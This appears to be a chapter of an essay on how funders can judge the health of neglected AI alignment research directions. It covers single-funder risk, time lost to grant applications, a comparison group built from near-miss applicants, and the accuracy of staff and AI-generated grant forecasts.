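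The best way to find out how many months of funding a researcher has left is to ask them. Thane Ruthenis, who works on building AI around a separate model of the world, appeared on one funding website with no money awarded. An automated search by the forecasting company FutureSearch found that he had already raised roughly $52,000 on Manifund, about four months' pay at $150,000 a year. The same search found that Abram Demski was funded through 2026 and had another $100,000 arranged. A donor who looked only at their open requests could easily have thought that both were about to stop work.

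Two funds that depend on Dustin Moskovitz should count as little more than one funder, because their money comes from the same source. The shallow review names five funders for guaranteed-safe AI but only the Astera Institute for brain-like AGI safety. In the NIH study, labs with several grants lost nobody to late payments, even though all the grants came from the same agency. Grants with different end dates can therefore protect researchers from a late payment, but only a second funder can protect them if the first changes its strategy.

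Restart time is the hardest to measure. The test suggested earlier, in which an outsider spends a month with the papers, works best with a definite task, such as reproducing one result from the published notes and code. At about $12,500 a month, testing three randomly chosen directions a year would cost $37,500. If the outsider gets stuck because only the researcher knows an important step, the next grant should pay for writing it down.

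A research direction needs attention if only one person could teach it, if it has only one funder or less than six months of funding, or if restarting it would take more than a year. These thresholds are judgments that nobody has tested. Many disfavored directions would meet at least one of these conditions today, so the funder should look first at those that meet several.

### When the money is spread too thin

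If each application takes two weeks and one in four succeeds, researchers spend an average of eight weeks on applications for every grant they win. Applying takes almost half their time if each grant is $50,000 and lasts four months, but about 15% if each is $150,000 and lasts a year.

A funder can ask grantees to state in each report how many weeks they spent raising money. If they typically report more than a quarter of their time, the funder should probably make fewer, larger grants. Grantees may understate the figure to look productive, so the funder should promise not to hold the answer against them.

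Other signs appear in the funder's records. Grantees take second jobs, or they stop running experiments and only read. Several ask for small top-ups in the same month. The funder gives most applicants half of what they requested, which feels fair but may leave nobody with enough. The worst sign is that the number of grants rises each year while the number of people who could teach a research direction stays the same.

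### Following the people who just missed

Sempere's review of the Long-Term Future Fund's early grants appears to be the only public grant-by-grant evaluation of an alignment funder. Sempere rated 23 of the grants, worth about $804,000 in total.

| Outcome | Grants | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | 10% |
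| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Between 48% and 74% of the grants met expectations, depending on what happened to the six whose outcomes were unknown. Sempere also had to work out afterwards what counted as expected. Many of the grants paid for things other than research, such as educational videos. He noticed that people who had already done similar work seemed to do much better. That is a reason to ask applicants for a sample of earlier work, though doing so favors those who could afford to work unpaid.

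The review had no comparison group, so it can't show what the grants changed. Giving What We Can evaluated the fund as a whole and chose to recommend it, partly because of its high-quality applicants, according to *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*. Such a recommendation helps donors, but it doesn't show which research would have stopped without the money, and it goes out of date when the staff change.

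A funder can easily create a comparison group if it plans ahead. Before announcing decisions, it records the 15 unsuccessful applicants it came closest to funding. Two years later, it asks them and the 15 winners of small grants whether they still work on the idea, who else does, and who paid for the work. The questionnaire can include each person's original plan, and staff can check a few answers at random. Paying each of the 30 people $200 to reply would cost $6,000.

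Funders already know which applicants they narrowly rejected. The Long-Term Future Fund once published a fictionalized list of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months, to show donors what more money would buy. It could have used the real list for an evaluation.

As in the earlier lottery example, 15 winners and 15 losers are enough to detect only a very large effect. Detecting a more moderate one would take about four years of applicants. The winners were probably somewhat stronger to begin with, so the comparison will overstate the grants' effect. The lottery avoids that bias, but with five winners a year, detecting any effect will take much longer.

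Some rejected applicants will find money elsewhere and continue their work. They should stay in the comparison, because they show that rejection did less harm than the funder feared. If nearly all of them continue, the funder is paying for work that others would support, and should look for applicants with more unusual ideas.

Evaluators should publish only the totals. Sempere kept his notes on individual grants private, partly because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk.

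### Forecasting what a grant will do

Staff at Open Philanthropy often attached predictions to their grants, such as a 70% chance that the recipient would reach a milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) counts 2,850 predictions across all the organization's causes. Staff had scored 743 of them as true or false.

Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The staff averaged 0.217. Events they gave a 60% chance happened about 60% of the time, but their forecasts didn't separate what would happen from what wouldn't very well. Prieto notes that the staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes.

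Predictions made with more than 90% confidence came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of them. A bigger problem is that the person who made a prediction usually scored it too. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, and they may differ from the scored ones.

FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* comes closer to what a funder needs. For each of 18 AI safety proposals, FutureSearch's AI forecaster estimated how likely it was that someone outside the project would visibly rely on the project's new work by the end of 2028, for example by building on its methods. It made three forecasts per proposal, assuming a donor gave nothing, part of the money requested, or all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

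Here are the forecasts for three alignment projects.

| Project | Request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demski, on tiling agents | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 7.6 points |
| Ruthenis, on world-models | $200,000 | 21% | 34% | 6.5 points |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 points |

Timaeus gains little because it already belongs to Resolution, which has plenty of money. This fits the case for small bets, but the last column is only a rough comparison because the three outcomes differ. Timaeus's presence on the list is also odd, since its request dated from 2024.

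None of these forecasts can be scored before the end of 2028, and FutureSearch sells the tool. When FutureSearch gave three of the proposals to another AI system, its estimates without a donation differed from the original ones by 4, 16 and 17 points. For 11 of the 18 projects, the full donation raised the estimate by less than 17 points. Some of the error may cancel when the same system makes both forecasts for a project, but nobody knows how much.

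The choice of outcome is a more serious problem for disfavored directions. Work that most researchers rate low will seldom attract users within two years, even if the grant succeeds. A better question would be whether at least two people will still spend half their time on the direction in two years. A grantmaker and a skeptic could each answer it before the decision, once assuming the grant is made and once assuming it is refused.

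Both answers matter because a donor's choice is itself evidence. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a post by a FutureSearch employee, points out that donors pick projects they expect to succeed, so a high success rate among funded projects may be weak evidence of what the money did.

The funder can check only one of the two forecasts for any one applicant. The near misses help here too, because the funder can score its "with a grant" forecasts on the people it paid and its "without a grant" forecasts on the people it turned down. Someone other than the staff should do the scoring. If the rejected applicants carry on much more often than the staff predicted, the staff have been overestimating how much their grants matter.
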